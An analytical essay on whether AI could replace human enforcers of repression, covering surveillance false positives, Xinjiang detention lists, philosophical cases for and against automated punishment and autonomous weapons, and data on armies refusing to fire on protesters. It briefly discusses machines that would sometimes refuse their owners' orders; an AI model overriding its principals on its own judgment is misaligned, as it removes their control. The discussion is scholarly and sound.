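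Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming who someone is when the state already has a suspect. Suppose the police know that one of 20 people painted a slogan. When a test with the same 99% accuracy as before flagged someone, it would be right about 84% of the time, because there are only 19 innocent people it could wrongly flag. Searching a whole city for a matching face would again flag too many innocent people, unless false matches are very rare or the police can narrow the search.

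Searching after the event also spares a government from having to predict who will act. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes a Russian pensioner, Yuri, whom the authorities identified from camera footage after he wrote "No to War" on buildings in red marker. He received three years of restricted freedom. This method finds people only after they have acted, which may be good enough against graffiti but is a poor defence against a coup.

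### Rulers who can live with false positives

Anastasopoulos and Lian assume that going after the wrong people harms a government, but some governments have willingly accepted that harm. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011), in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, compared a model of dictatorship with records from Stalin's archives, and argue that a rational dictator with poor information about his enemies will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not enemies. An earlier version, *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (2006), describes how Moscow set each region a target number of victims. In 1930–32 and 1937–38, special tribunals had 715,272 people shot and sent 928,892 to camps, in total about 1.5% of the country's adults. The hypothetical system above, in which one flag in a thousand is correct, flags 1% of the population, so a ruler prepared to do what Stalin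 did could punish everyone it flags.

Chinese police in Xinjiang came close to treating a computer's list this way. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists obtained police documents from 2017, which the Chinese government called fabricated but outside experts judged authentic. In one week that June, a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform listed 24,412 people as "suspicious", most of them presumably Uyghurs, the region's largest Muslim minority. Police put 15,683 of them in internment camps and formally arrested another 706, so about two-thirds lost their freedom. Officers did check the names, and The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports that they placed a further 2,096 people under surveillance. But their instructions were to detain people unless suspicion could be "ruled out", which made checking much quicker than if they had needed proof. Human Rights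 Watch's analysis of a different list of detainees, published by IFEX, strongly suggests that most of those flagged had done nothing illegal or violent.

Mistakes can even help a government that wants widespread fear. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst who studies China's use of data, told ICIJ that people are afraid partly because "you don't know when you're not OK". But fear makes people obey only if they believe that obeying keeps them safer, and each innocent person the police take away weakens that belief. A government can also tolerate more mistakes against a small minority than against the families of its own soldiers. In Xinjiang, the computer only supplied names, and the camps still needed staff for their guard posts, patrols and double-locked dormitories.

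Governments can also create fear with less effort by making people believe that somebody might be watching. Bencherif (2026), in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, reports that 11 African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, and argues that they rarely have to punish anyone because people who know about the cameras hold back. Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that this works for a time, but call it a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could be watching any inmate at any moment. Citizens who pretend to be loyal also mislead the ruler about how angry they are, and the bluff can stop working once people see the system fail.

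But the pretence also misleads the opposition. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* that in a sufficiently repressive country, the ruler's opponents are also unsure how popular he is. People who can't tell how many others share their anger have good reason to stay at home.

The evidence on whether surveillance deters dissent is mixed. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, report that recorded protests in China have kept rising while digital control has deepened, though nobody knows how many more there would have been without those controls. They also find that surveillance has made it much harder to organise anonymously. They expect AI to help would-be autocrats more than established ones, because China spent decades building networks of neighbourhood committees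 and local police, while a newer regime can buy some of the same capacity ready-made.

Even a ruler who can buy surveillance cameras needs another means of control once people stop fearing them. Iran's government had AI cameras on its streets in January 2026 but still used gunmen to put down mass protests. This is good evidence that cameras can't replace gunmen, but it is little help in judging whether armed machines could.

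## The case for giving punishment and force to machines

Some philosophers and engineers would welcome machines replacing the people who punish and use force, because they think people do both badly. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh goes furthest, arguing in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016) that anyone who values the rule of law should want to automate as much of the law as possible, including writing, applying and enforcing it.

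### Impartial rules and biased people

For MacIntosh, the purpose of the rule of law is to have people live by principles applied impartially for everyone's benefit. But the people who apply those principles have biases, get tired, act on impulse and can't work out everything the principles imply. Engineers could build machines without these failings, and he calls using them "the perfection of the rule of law".

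He adds that legal institutions already work rather like machines. Legislators make the rules, judges interpret them, and police arrest people who seem to have broken them, so each group carries out decisions made higher up. Officials who use a checklist to decide which refugees may enter a country are "very slow cogs" in a program that somebody else wrote. Because the work is divided this way, a machine would only have to do one job at least as well as the person who does it now, without understanding all of law and morality. It could also make some mistakes, just as courts are kept even though they sometimes convict innocent people.

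MacIntosh expected reasoning to be easier to automate than perception. Tax software can spot an incorrect payment once someone has entered the figures, but he thought it would be very hard to get a machine to recognise a signature on a cheque. For the same reason, he thought a robot general would be easier to build than a robot soldier. This suggests that governments could automate judges before arresting officers.

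Programmers have biases too, and could build them into the machine. MacIntosh replies that they would at least work without time pressure, and that colleagues, overseers and interest groups would check the result. This is a real advantage, because a police force could consult the public on the program that will decide whom to arrest, which it can't do in the middle of an arrest.

### Laws that need interpreting

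Some laws, such as speed limits, are simple rules, but much of the law consists of standards, such as "reasonable force", that someone has to interpret in each case. Elizabeth Joh's *Policing Police Robots* (2016) points out that the US Supreme Court has avoided giving an exclusive list of what makes police force reasonable. Even precise rules can conflict. In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), Kevin Schieman considers a military order that lets soldiers target unmarked vehicles. An unmarked vehicle collecting the wounded seems to deserve the protection that the laws of war give to medical staff, but fighters have often used such vehicles to recover valuable weapons. Schieman argues that the right decision depends on the context as well as the rules.

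MacIntosh addresses this difficulty by distinguishing a "rote" conception of law, in which officials apply unambiguous rules literally, from a "deliberation" conception, in which people argue about what ambiguous rules mean. Even on the second conception, he thinks machines could handle parking fines and most tax returns. For harder cases, he suggests some deliberately crude machines. One would give lighter sentences to more remorseful offenders, after a human interviewer had scored their remorse from one to ten. Another would choose at random among the interpretations that the two sides proposed, then search past cases for an argument to support its choice. If it found none, it would try another interpretation. MacIntosh thinks law is only ever "good enough", so people who didn't know the choice was random might find the verdicts perfectly plausible.

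This reply gives up much of what made automation attractive. If two people did the same thing on the same day, the second machine might acquit one and convict the other, which is impartial only in the way that a lottery is. Programmers could make it follow its own precedents, but then a single coin toss would settle the law for all later defendants. The remorse formula has a different flaw. An interviewer who found well-spoken defendants more sincere would give them higher scores, and the machine would turn this bias into shorter sentences.

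Today's language models can do better than choose at random between rival interpretations of a law, because they can compare the arguments for each. But someone still has to choose when several interpretations are defensible, and a government that used one model in every court would give the people who trained it a lot of influence over what the law means.

### The same mistake in every case

MacIntosh (2021) writes in *Fire and Forget* that once a robot has learned to make good moral decisions, engineers can copy its "moral circuit" into other robots. They can copy a bad one just as easily. Suppose 10 of a country's 500 judges misread a sentencing law. If all the judges hear the same number of cases, the mistake affects 2% of defendants, whose lawyers can cite the other 490 judges on appeal. If one program replaced all 500 judges and misread the same law, every defendant would get the wrong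 sentence, and their lawyers would have no other judges' rulings to compare it with.

But an engineer could correct every copy of the program overnight, while a ministry of justice would have to find and retrain the ten judges. Automation could therefore reduce wrong sentences in the long run, if somebody notices the mistakes and wants to correct them.

Some mistakes are hard to notice because the data seem to confirm them. Joh discusses software that uses arrest records to predict where crime will happen. If it sent patrol robots to neighbourhoods where police had already made many arrests, the robots would probably lead to more arrests there, and the software would appear to have been right. Human police can make the same mistake, but they also let many minor offences go. Joh doubts that the world would be better if tireless robots enforced laws against minor offences much more often in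 neighbourhoods already policed aggressively.

### Sparing people the guilt of killing

MacIntosh also wants to protect the people who do the killing. He imagines a case in which some people must die to save many others, but killing them would leave a person traumatised, or coarsened and so more likely to do wrong later. He thinks a machine should do the killing instead, because it has no conscience to injure. He would also remove a human from the loop if her instructions were so detailed that she had no real decision to make, because she would still bear the guilt. The argument would apply equally to prison staff who carry out executions.

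A firing squad protects its members differently, by leaving each unsure who fired the fatal shot. MacIntosh imagines a squad of drone operators who each launch an autonomous drone at the same target. If the operators could follow the drones' progress, each might recall his own on learning that it was likely to kill the target. The target might then survive, or the last operator might have to bear the guilt alone. MacIntosh concludes that the operators must not recall the drones, even if they can.

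Another philosopher, Erich Riesen, defends spreading guilt in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022). He compares guilt to pain, and thinks it is better for a hundred people to feel one unit each than for one person to feel a hundred. He would therefore prefer that a panel of eleven people decide on a drone strike rather than a single commander, even if both were equally likely to decide correctly. With autonomous weapons, the designers, manufacturers and regulators could share the blame for a wrongful death. Riesen admits that shared blame might make a drone pilot less careful, but says it would not affect a machine.

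It could still affect the people who send the machine. The panel is also a poor analogy, because its eleven members would hear the case and could vote against the strike, while an engineer who wrote part of the targeting software years earlier could do neither.

Both philosophers assume that the killing is justified. If it isn't, the operators' guilt is warranted and may be the only thing that stops the killing. Everyone else should then hope that a squad of operators calls back its drones one after another. MacIntosh's arrangement would be as useful to a government that wanted to kill peaceful protesters as to one fighting a just war.

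### Machines with no life to protect

Soldiers who aren't sure whether a stranger is armed may shoot because they could be killed if they wait. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot needn't "shoot first", because it doesn't need to protect itself and a commander can sacrifice it. It could also be free of anger and the desire for revenge.

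Arkin thinks that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers, partly because soldiers set a low standard. He cites a 2006 survey by the US Army's Surgeon General in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq said they had mistreated noncombatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. In the same survey, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. The survey is good evidence about people, but it can't show that robots would do better. Arkin's group had tested its own prototype only in simulation, and he listed distinguishing fighters from civilians as an unsolved problem.

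Matt Scherer's *On Robot-delivered Bombs* (2016) extends the argument to the police, since an officer who operates a robot from a control room has no reason to panic and shoot in self-defence. Joh adds that American courts make considerable allowance for officers' fear, even when it is mistaken. She argues that if the law treated a police robot as mere property, the robot should not be allowed to defend itself against a human attacker. Courts could then hold robots to a stricter standard than officers.

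In Scherer's example, however, a person still decides whether to shoot. The benefit comes from moving the officer out of danger, and a remote-operated robot does that as well as an autonomous one. Riesen accepts that his similar argument for non-lethal force applies equally to remote-controlled drones. Anyone who wants AI to decide whether to use force needs a further reason, such as evidence that the system judges threats better than a calm officer watching a screen.

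Removing the danger to officers may also lead the police to use force more often. Scherer was writing a few days after Dallas police killed Micah Johnson, who had shot five officers dead. They had cornered him and sent in a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot with a pound of explosive, because they thought other options would put officers in grave danger. Scherer considered this fairly reasonable in an exceptional case, but feared that the lack of risk would make robot-delivered force routine. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, warned that police might consider remote force in a much larger number of less serious situations. Ryan Calo, an expert on robotics law, told Fortune (2016) that lethal robots at routine stops would make officers less aware of what was happening and make it easier for a confrontation to escalate.

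The price of robots also matters. In *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*, an early draft of his argument, MacIntosh (2014) accepts that robots could take more risks than soldiers, but points out that losing an expensive one might lead to more deaths later. An army could therefore have good reason to let its robots defend themselves. It would have less reason if they were cheap, but cheap robots would also be easier to deploy widely.

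In a later article, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin supports a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they meet international standards. He envisages robots working alongside soldiers in narrow situations in wars between states, not in the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks there is something ethically wrong with letting machines choose targets, but he accepts that the case for it in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged. Policing a city is much more like counterinsurgency than like a naval battle, so Arkin's argument is weakest where a government would use robots against its own people.

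### Mercy and refusal

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, as MacIntosh presents her view, thinks people can learn about morality from what they are about to do. A person may set out to kill someone because she believes justice requires it, then find that she can't do it and decide that justice requires mercy. If a machine did the killing for her, she would lose that chance to reconsider.

MacIntosh replies that someone who expected to feel compassion, and allowed for it when she decided, has no new reason to change her mind when she feels it. She can also learn afterwards, by talking to witnesses and relatives or studying film of the event. But whatever she learns then comes too late for the person she killed. Mercy is most valuable when a case has some feature that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, and programmers can't write an exception for that. They could have the machine refer unusual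 cases to a person, as MacIntosh suggests, but this would bring back the human judgement he wanted to remove. He also concedes that a judge may have a duty to feel something when passing sentence, for instance to express the community's disapproval.

His concession about disobedience is more damaging. He says that understanding the law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, so a machine that obeyed it blindly would not fully understand it. A machine fit to take over all law enforcement would therefore sometimes refuse its owner's orders, and few governments would want to buy one. Arkin mentions the military's possible reluctance to let robots refuse orders as an objection to his own proposal. A ruler who wanted to replace soldiers because they might refuse to shoot would be even more reluctant.

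### Bad laws, perfectly enforced

People often escape bad laws because the police are too busy to enforce them or choose not to. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog argues that this inefficiency is a useful safeguard, because lawmakers wrote some laws expecting officials to be lenient. A penalty that seems tolerable when the police catch one offender in a hundred could be ruinous if a machine caught every one.

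Perfect enforcement could also prevent bad laws from changing. Schneier's *The Value of Breaking the Law* gives the example of Minnesota, where sodomy laws in effect made homosexuality illegal until 2001 and same-sex marriage became legal in 2013. If the police had caught and jailed every offender since the 1850s, few people could have lived openly enough to persuade their neighbours that the law was wrong. Bart Custers similarly argues in *The Right to Break the Law* (2023) that a legal system needs some people to deviate from its rules, much as a species needs variation, so that it can adapt when ideas of fairness change.

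A supporter of automation could reply that strict enforcement would make bad laws unpopular sooner. If a machine fined every legislator who drove slightly over the speed limit, the limit might soon go up. Strict enforcement could help change laws that most people break, but it would not have helped gay people in Minnesota, who were a small minority and would have been in prison.

### Who controls the machine

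MacIntosh answers many of these worries by arguing that "meaningful moral control" matters more than human control. He would rather have a good robot that killed only people who deserved it than a bad person who killed people who didn't. Most people would agree, but a government can offer that choice only if it wants a good robot and knows how to build one. *Fire and Forget* assumes that whoever activates the weapon has morally acceptable goals.

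MacIntosh tries to justify this assumption in his 2014 draft. He argues that only a very large and advanced society could produce the most powerful autonomous weapons, and that a society must be approximately just to grow that large. He thought China and Russia were already moving closer to the West. But by 2016, according to Joh, China had a patrol robot called AnBot that could grab people and use an electrified riot-control device on a remote operator's command. In 2017, police used computer-generated lists to fill the camps in Xinjiang, which is stronger evidence that a technically advanced state need not be just.

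MacIntosh knew how much depended on this assumption. He ends the draft by imagining an ideal machine that would kill or imprison only aggressors whom nothing else could stop. It would offer other discontented people work, apologies, redress or therapy, and pay for this by taxing the unjustly rich. He writes that he "would take it all back" if he didn't think that autonomous weapons would mostly be used as part of a similarly just system. By his own standard, his argument doesn't support automated repression. It might justify automating some policing and punishment in a country with fair courts and elections, but a later government that abolished both would still have the machines.

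## The case that a person must decide and carry out punishment

Many philosophers and lawyers would object even to MacIntosh's good robot, which kills only people who deserve it. They think that a person must decide on a punishment, however accurate the machine is, and some think that a person must carry it out too. To test their arguments, suppose that Adams and Baker committed a murder together and are equally guilty. A judge convicts Adams and sentences him to death, a governor orders the execution, and an executioner injects the drug. One program convicts Baker and sentences him to death, another orders the execution, and a machine injects the drug. Both men die on the same morning from the same dose.

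Opponents of the death penalty will think the state wronged both men. The question here is whether it wronged Baker in a way that it did not wrong Adams. The answer may depend on which stage the state automated, so it also helps to imagine a version in which a human judge or governor handles Baker's case and the machine only gives the injection.

### Dignity

One argument starts from human dignity, the worth that everyone has simply as a person. The UN's expert on unlawful killings at the time, Christof Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, used it against autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) develops it further. It has three premises and a conclusion:

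1. Anyone who decides to kill a person must take into account what that person's life is worth.
2. Only a being that understands the value of a life, and what it means to lose one, can do this.
3. Machines do not understand these things.
4. So a machine that decides to kill someone violates that person's dignity.

According to Human Rights Watch, whether a killing respects dignity depends on the process behind it, so this objection would stand even if the machine never made an error. In support of the second premise, the organisation quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who thinks people can understand the value of a life because they are mortal and have experienced loss. Heyns reports that Asaro also thinks the laws of war implicitly require a human decision to kill, so every death that results from a machine's decision is arbitrary.

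Heyns was writing mainly about war, but he says most legal and moral codes assume that a human will decide whenever someone faces death or "other grave consequences". He also points out that legal systems around the world avoid trying people in their absence, which he takes as a sign that important decisions call for personal contact. Unlike Baker, Adams had that contact with his judge.

One objection is that a bullet doesn't understand what it does either. Supporters of the argument can reply that a bullet decides nothing, and that the person who fires it can understand what it will do. Landmines are a harder case, because nobody decides to kill the particular person who steps on one. Heyns accepts that the argument also counts against landmines, and includes the lack of a human decision among the reasons states banned them.

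The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, thinks the implication goes much further than landmines. A soldier who fires a mortar at enemy positions doesn't choose which of the men there will die, and nobody may ever know why one man died and not another. If the mortar doesn't violate the dead man's dignity, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon would by picking one soldier from a group its programmer told it to attack. Leveringhaus also doesn't think that human attackers always have the value of life in mind. In the Kosovo war, NATO pilots released their bombs from 15,000 feet, at coordinates someone had given them, and never saw the people below.

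These objections to the dignity argument are good ones in war, because killing in war is impersonal. A soldier often dies because he was in the wrong place. A criminal court, by contrast, singles out one person and gives reasons for harming him in particular. If a program convicts and sentences Baker, nobody may ever ask whether he should die. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down North Carolina's mandatory death penalty partly because the law treated the people condemned under it as a faceless mass rather than as individuals. So the dignity argument seems stronger against an automated judge than against the weapons it was meant for.

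The North Carolina case also suggests that ignoring the individual isn't unique to machines, since people wrote that law. Human Rights Watch objects that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points and can't consider their motives or background. That is a fair criticism of a weapon that recognises body heat, but a current language model could read everything in Baker's file, including letters from his mother, and might do so more carefully than a tired judge.

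For this reason Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, argues that the objection is really about consciousness. A machine might reason at length about how to preserve life, and take great risks to do so, without experiencing anything. Haiden compares the machine to a newspaper critic who doesn't appreciate music. If the paper sends her to a piano recital, this seems disrespectful to the pianist, even if she works hard and writes a fair review. But he adds that people can interpret such a gesture differently. The pianist might be pleased to get a widely read critic, and Baker might prefer a program that had no wish to be re-elected.

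Another version of the argument is that nobody can plead with a machine. Haiden replies that a robot programmed to spare people who surrender would be more predictable than a soldier, who might torture them. The reply is weaker for a prisoner asking for mercy, because he may have a reason that no programmer foresaw. However, Adams's executioner has no authority to spare him, so the governor is the one who needs to be able to listen to his plea.

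The second premise also raises a problem about human judges. Suppose Adams's judge spent the hearing thinking about lunch. If dignity requires a judge actually to weigh the prisoner's life, the state violated Adams's dignity too. If it requires only that the judge could have done so, it isn't clear how an ability the judge didn't use helped Adams. In a later article that Haiden quotes, Heyns says some people lack an understanding of life's importance but machines can never have it. That is a reason to prefer human judges in general, but it doesn't show that Baker was worse off than Adams. Perhaps the best reply is that the judge failed in a duty to Adams, and an appeal court could order another judge to weigh his life properly. Baker's program did exactly what the state wanted from it, so an appeal court would have no lapse to correct.

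Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, expect the feeling of disrespect to fade because what counts as an insult depends partly on convention. People were once reluctant to use supermarket self-checkout machines, for example, but soon got used to them. Simpson and Müller may be right about how people would come to feel. But people also got used to public hangings, so familiarity is weak evidence that a practice is acceptable.

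If the dignity argument succeeds, it is a reason for a person to decide the verdict and sentence, where someone has to judge what Baker deserves, and to give the execution order, when someone can still hear a plea. It gives little reason to require a person to carry out the physical act. Once a judge has weighed Baker's life and a governor has refused him mercy, nothing is left to decide, and using an injecting machine insults him no more than using a guillotine would.

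### Responsibility

Now suppose that Adams and Baker were innocent, and that the judge's decision and the program's were both based on the same witness's lies. Adams's mother can ask the judge why he believed the witness and the governor why she refused a reprieve, but it is less clear whom Baker's mother should ask.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that this problem makes autonomous weapons unethical. He holds that killing in war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for each death. In his view, an army that doesn't care about this treats its enemies like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendered soldiers, and asks who could be tried for it.

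Sparrow considers who could fairly be punished if an aircraft that chooses its own targets attacks the wrong people. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen. If the aircraft also learns from experience, it may do things that they could neither predict nor control, and Sparrow thinks that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer knowingly took a risk, as an officer does when firing artillery that may miss. But the more the aircraft's choices are its own, the less fair it is to punish the officer for them. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it can't suffer. A machine that could suffer in the relevant way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do.

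Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who is independent enough to act unpredictably but not mature enough to take the blame. Simpson and Müller accept the comparison but draw the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight, and nobody doubts that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children committed. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it, just as it is negligent to give a learner the car keys and stay at home. Simpson and Müller contrast this with the murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys in Britain in 1993. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, perhaps nobody was fully responsible. But a government that chooses to let a program pass death sentences knows that someone may die as a result.

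This seems to me a matter on which Simpson and Müller have the better of the argument, at least when the program is unreliable.

 It is less clear what follows when the program is very reliable.

Simpson and Müller accept that a gap in blame would then remain, and they compare it to a bridge collapse. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, the deaths may be nobody's fault. They would permit autonomous weapons that sometimes kill civilians if the weapons put civilians at less risk than human soldiers would and the risk is as low as technology allows. In the courts, suppose judges wrongly convict four in every hundred defendants, while the best possible program wrongly convicts one. If Baker is that one, there may be nobody to blame for his death, although the state might still owe his mother compensation.

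Human courts leave the same gap. If the lying witness was convincing enough, Adams's judge did nothing wrong either. But Adams's mother can get an explanation from the judge, whose reputation depends on it. A program could print out its reasons, but it has no reputation to lose. *Autonomised harming* (Eggert, 2023) identifies a further loss, that of rectificatory justice, which means putting right a wrong. Eggert treats it as valuable in itself, so it has to be weighed against any harm that machines would prevent.

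Applying Simpson and Müller's standard to repression raises a bigger problem. They want public authorities to decide how reliable the machines must be and to test them before use. That may work in what they call a well-ordered society, but in a dictatorship, the government using the machines would also decide how many innocent people they could acceptably kill.

A law could fill the gap by making a named person responsible. Heyns mentions proposals to assign responsibility in advance, to divide it among several people, and to record every use of lethal force for later review. A justice minister, for example, might have to answer for every sentence that a program passed. Sparrow would object that it is unfair to punish people for decisions they didn't control. This is a good reason not to send the minister to prison, but the law could still require her to explain the decision or resign. The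 state can also pay compensation without blaming anyone for giving an order. Leveringhaus gives the example of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base in Afghanistan and went on a shooting rampage. The United States compensated the victims' families, although Bales had acted outside the chain of command.

Naming a responsible official also helps protect the living, because officials who expect to answer for a killing have a reason to avoid it. This works only if they can affect the result. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft because an AI system has marked it as hostile, and asks whether the pilot is responsible if the system was wrong. A governor who signs Baker's death warrant but can't find out why the program convicted him is in much the same position.

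The argument from responsibility therefore mainly supports having a person give the order. That person must be able to refuse, and must answer for not refusing. The argument applies to the verdict only in that this person must be able to examine it. It doesn't require a human executioner, because the prison can answer for a failed injection machine as a hospital answers for a faulty pump.

### Condemnation

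A parking fine and a fine for minor assault might be the same amount, but only the fine for assault expresses serious moral disapproval. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg used this kind of contrast in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) to distinguish punishments from mere penalties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* notes that philosophers have since widely accepted that punishment expresses condemnation of the offender. *Punishment as Language* describes the broader view that punishment is a kind of language in which society condemns the crime.

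An argument against automated punishment needs two more steps. The first is that only a moral agent, meaning a being that can understand right and wrong and answer for its own conduct, can condemn someone. The second is that programs are not moral agents. If both are true, a program can harm Baker but can't punish him. It might generate a stern speech about the murder, but the speech would no more express blame than a recorded helpline message expresses regret about the wait.

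The British philosopher Antony Duff argues that punishment should communicate with offenders, not just express something about them. A trial calls on the defendant to answer a charge, and the sentence should help him see that he did wrong and make amends. This requires someone who can listen to his answer and, if it is a good one, change their mind about him.

The best objection is that a judge could condemn Baker and leave a machine to carry out the punishment. Feinberg's definition allows for this, because it counts condemnation by the people in whose name an authority punishes. Adams's executioner may privately think Adams is innocent, but the court has still condemned him. Prisons have always relied on things that can't blame anyone, as the title of Skillen's *How to Say Things with Walls* suggests. Skillen accepts that "expression" sums up much of what lies behind punishment, though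 he thinks the word conceals a mixture of different things.

Feinberg thought it could matter who inflicts a punishment, as lecture notes from Pomona College point out. In one of his examples, a pilot from one country fires on another country's aircraft, and the victims' government demands that the pilot's own government punish him. By punishing him, his government would disown what he did, which no foreign court could do on its behalf. But this disavowal depends on which government punishes the pilot, and it would be just as clear if his cell locked automatically.

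It would be harder to automate the verdict and have a judge read it out. People can adopt words that someone else wrote, as a minister does when she signs a civil servant's letter after reading it and agreeing with it. If she signs without reading, and the letter accuses a man of murder, it is doubtful that she has accused him. Similarly, a judge who reads out a program's verdict on Baker condemns him only if she has considered the case and believes he is guilty. Otherwise the public would be condemning Baker even though nobody acting for it had judged him.

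The argument from condemnation is therefore strongest against automating the verdict. Whether it also applies to carrying out the sentence depends on what the sentence is. An execution fits Duff's theory badly, whoever performs it, because it leaves the prisoner no time to make amends. A year of probation fits much better, but an ankle tag can't respond to what the offender says, as an officer who meets him every week can. On this view there is more reason to keep people involved in probation than in lethal injection.

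The argument doesn't apply to many penalties. Feinberg used his theory to explain why the law tolerates fines for people who were not at fault but is much less willing to imprison them. A machine that issues parking fines doesn't need to blame anyone. But a government can't escape the argument just by calling a punishment something else. According to the Pomona notes, Feinberg wanted to expose attempts to punish people without the usual legal safeguards. A travel ban that marks someone as disloyal might be such an attempt. The argument applies less to a soldier who shoots into a crowd, since he may be trying to clear the street rather than condemn anybody.

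### The physical act

If a judge has convicted Baker and a governor has ordered his death, none of these arguments gives a strong reason why a person, rather than a machine, should inject the drug. Leveringhaus offers a better argument that doesn't depend on dignity: a person can refuse to carry out an order, while an autonomous weapon will attack once it has selected a target. Killing an enemy soldier may be permissible even when sparing him would be better, and people sometimes hold their fire out of pity. Heyns and another UN expert, Maina Kiai, took a similar position on protests. Human Rights Watch quotes their view that police must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force".

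Leveringhaus admits that if autonomous weapons saved enough lives, it might be right to use them despite losing the possibility of refusal, although he puts the burden of proof on their defenders. That possibility also matters less in an execution than in a battle. A soldier may see that a man is unarmed when his commander doesn't know it, but Adams's executioner probably knows nothing that the judge and the governor haven't heard.

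Still, Adams's executioner might refuse, and nothing comparable could happen in Baker's case. A refusal might delay Adams's execution by only a day while the prison found someone else. But a government that wanted to kill ten thousand prisoners would need many more people to agree, and it would be much harder to replace them if they refused together.

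## Whether human enforcers restrain violence more than machines would

An army that refuses an order can bring a ruler down. The fear of automated repression rests partly on the premises that needing human enforcers restrains rulers and that machines would not refuse orders. Political scientists have studied the first premise by tallying how armies respond when rulers want crowds cleared. Evidence on the second is newer and comes mainly from tests in which people asked AI models to help a dictator.

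### When a ruler needs the army

In *Mass Protests and the Military*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) identified 40 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which an authoritarian ruler's survival seemed to depend on his soldiers. In each case, the government faced mostly peaceful mass protests that the police had tried and failed to stop. They sorted the cases by what the military's leaders did. In what they call a loyalty shift, the army declines to use large-scale force, either by staying in its barracks or by openly siding with the protesters.

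| The army's response | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repressed the protests | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Shifted its loyalty | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 1 of 5 known |

In 21 of the 40 cases, the army would not save the ruler, and 19 of those rulers were out of power within a year. East Germany's army stayed in its barracks in 1989. In Tunisia in 2011, soldiers climbed out of their armoured vehicles and took pictures with the demonstrators.

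An obedient army often failed to keep a ruler in power. Of the 19 rulers who had one, 12 fell anyway, usually because their own allies turned on them. In 1970, for example, Poland's army and police bloodily put down a shipyard workers' uprising, and the party leader's colleagues soon pushed him out. If obedient machines had replaced the 21 armies that refused, and those rulers had then survived as often as the 19 with obedient armies, about eight of them would have kept power for the year, instead of two. This estimate is crude. It may be too high, because armies may be readier to obey a ruler who already looks secure, in which case obedience would have helped the others less. But machines could also help a ruler more than this, if they let him do without the allies who pushed other rulers out.

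Police or other security forces had already used force in all 40 cases, so many of the people who first faced the crowds must have obeyed orders. But the count can't include rulers who never ordered a crackdown because they feared how the army would respond. Nobody knows how many there were, and they may be the best evidence that human enforcers restrain rulers.

Soldiers also restrain rulers by threatening to overthrow them. Croissant and colleagues cite data showing that coups by soldiers or other insiders removed a third of the autocrats who fell between 1950 and 2012, while nonviolent mass protests removed only 7%. Replacing soldiers with machines that could not plot would remove this threat. The public would lose less than rulers would gain, because coup leaders tend to install another dictator.

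### Why soldiers refuse

The best-known research on the subject suggests that soldiers are more willing to shoot at people who shoot back. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth, compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. The mainly nonviolent ones succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. One explanation it gives is that violence against unarmed people tends to backfire because it disgusts some of the government's own supporters. A soldier can also change sides more safely if the other side isn't trying to kill him.

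They counted a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, not when individuals deserted. When a government had responded with violence, defections more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. If "chances" here means odds, as is usual in such models, a campaign with one chance in three would have more than two in three after a defection. But soldiers may also abandon a ruler because they can see that he is losing, and it is hard to tell from the data whether their defection caused his defeat.

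Stephan and Chenoweth tested directly whether nonviolence made defections more likely and found no significant effect. Defections did accompany more of the successful nonviolent campaigns (52%) than of the successful violent ones (32%), which fits the theory.

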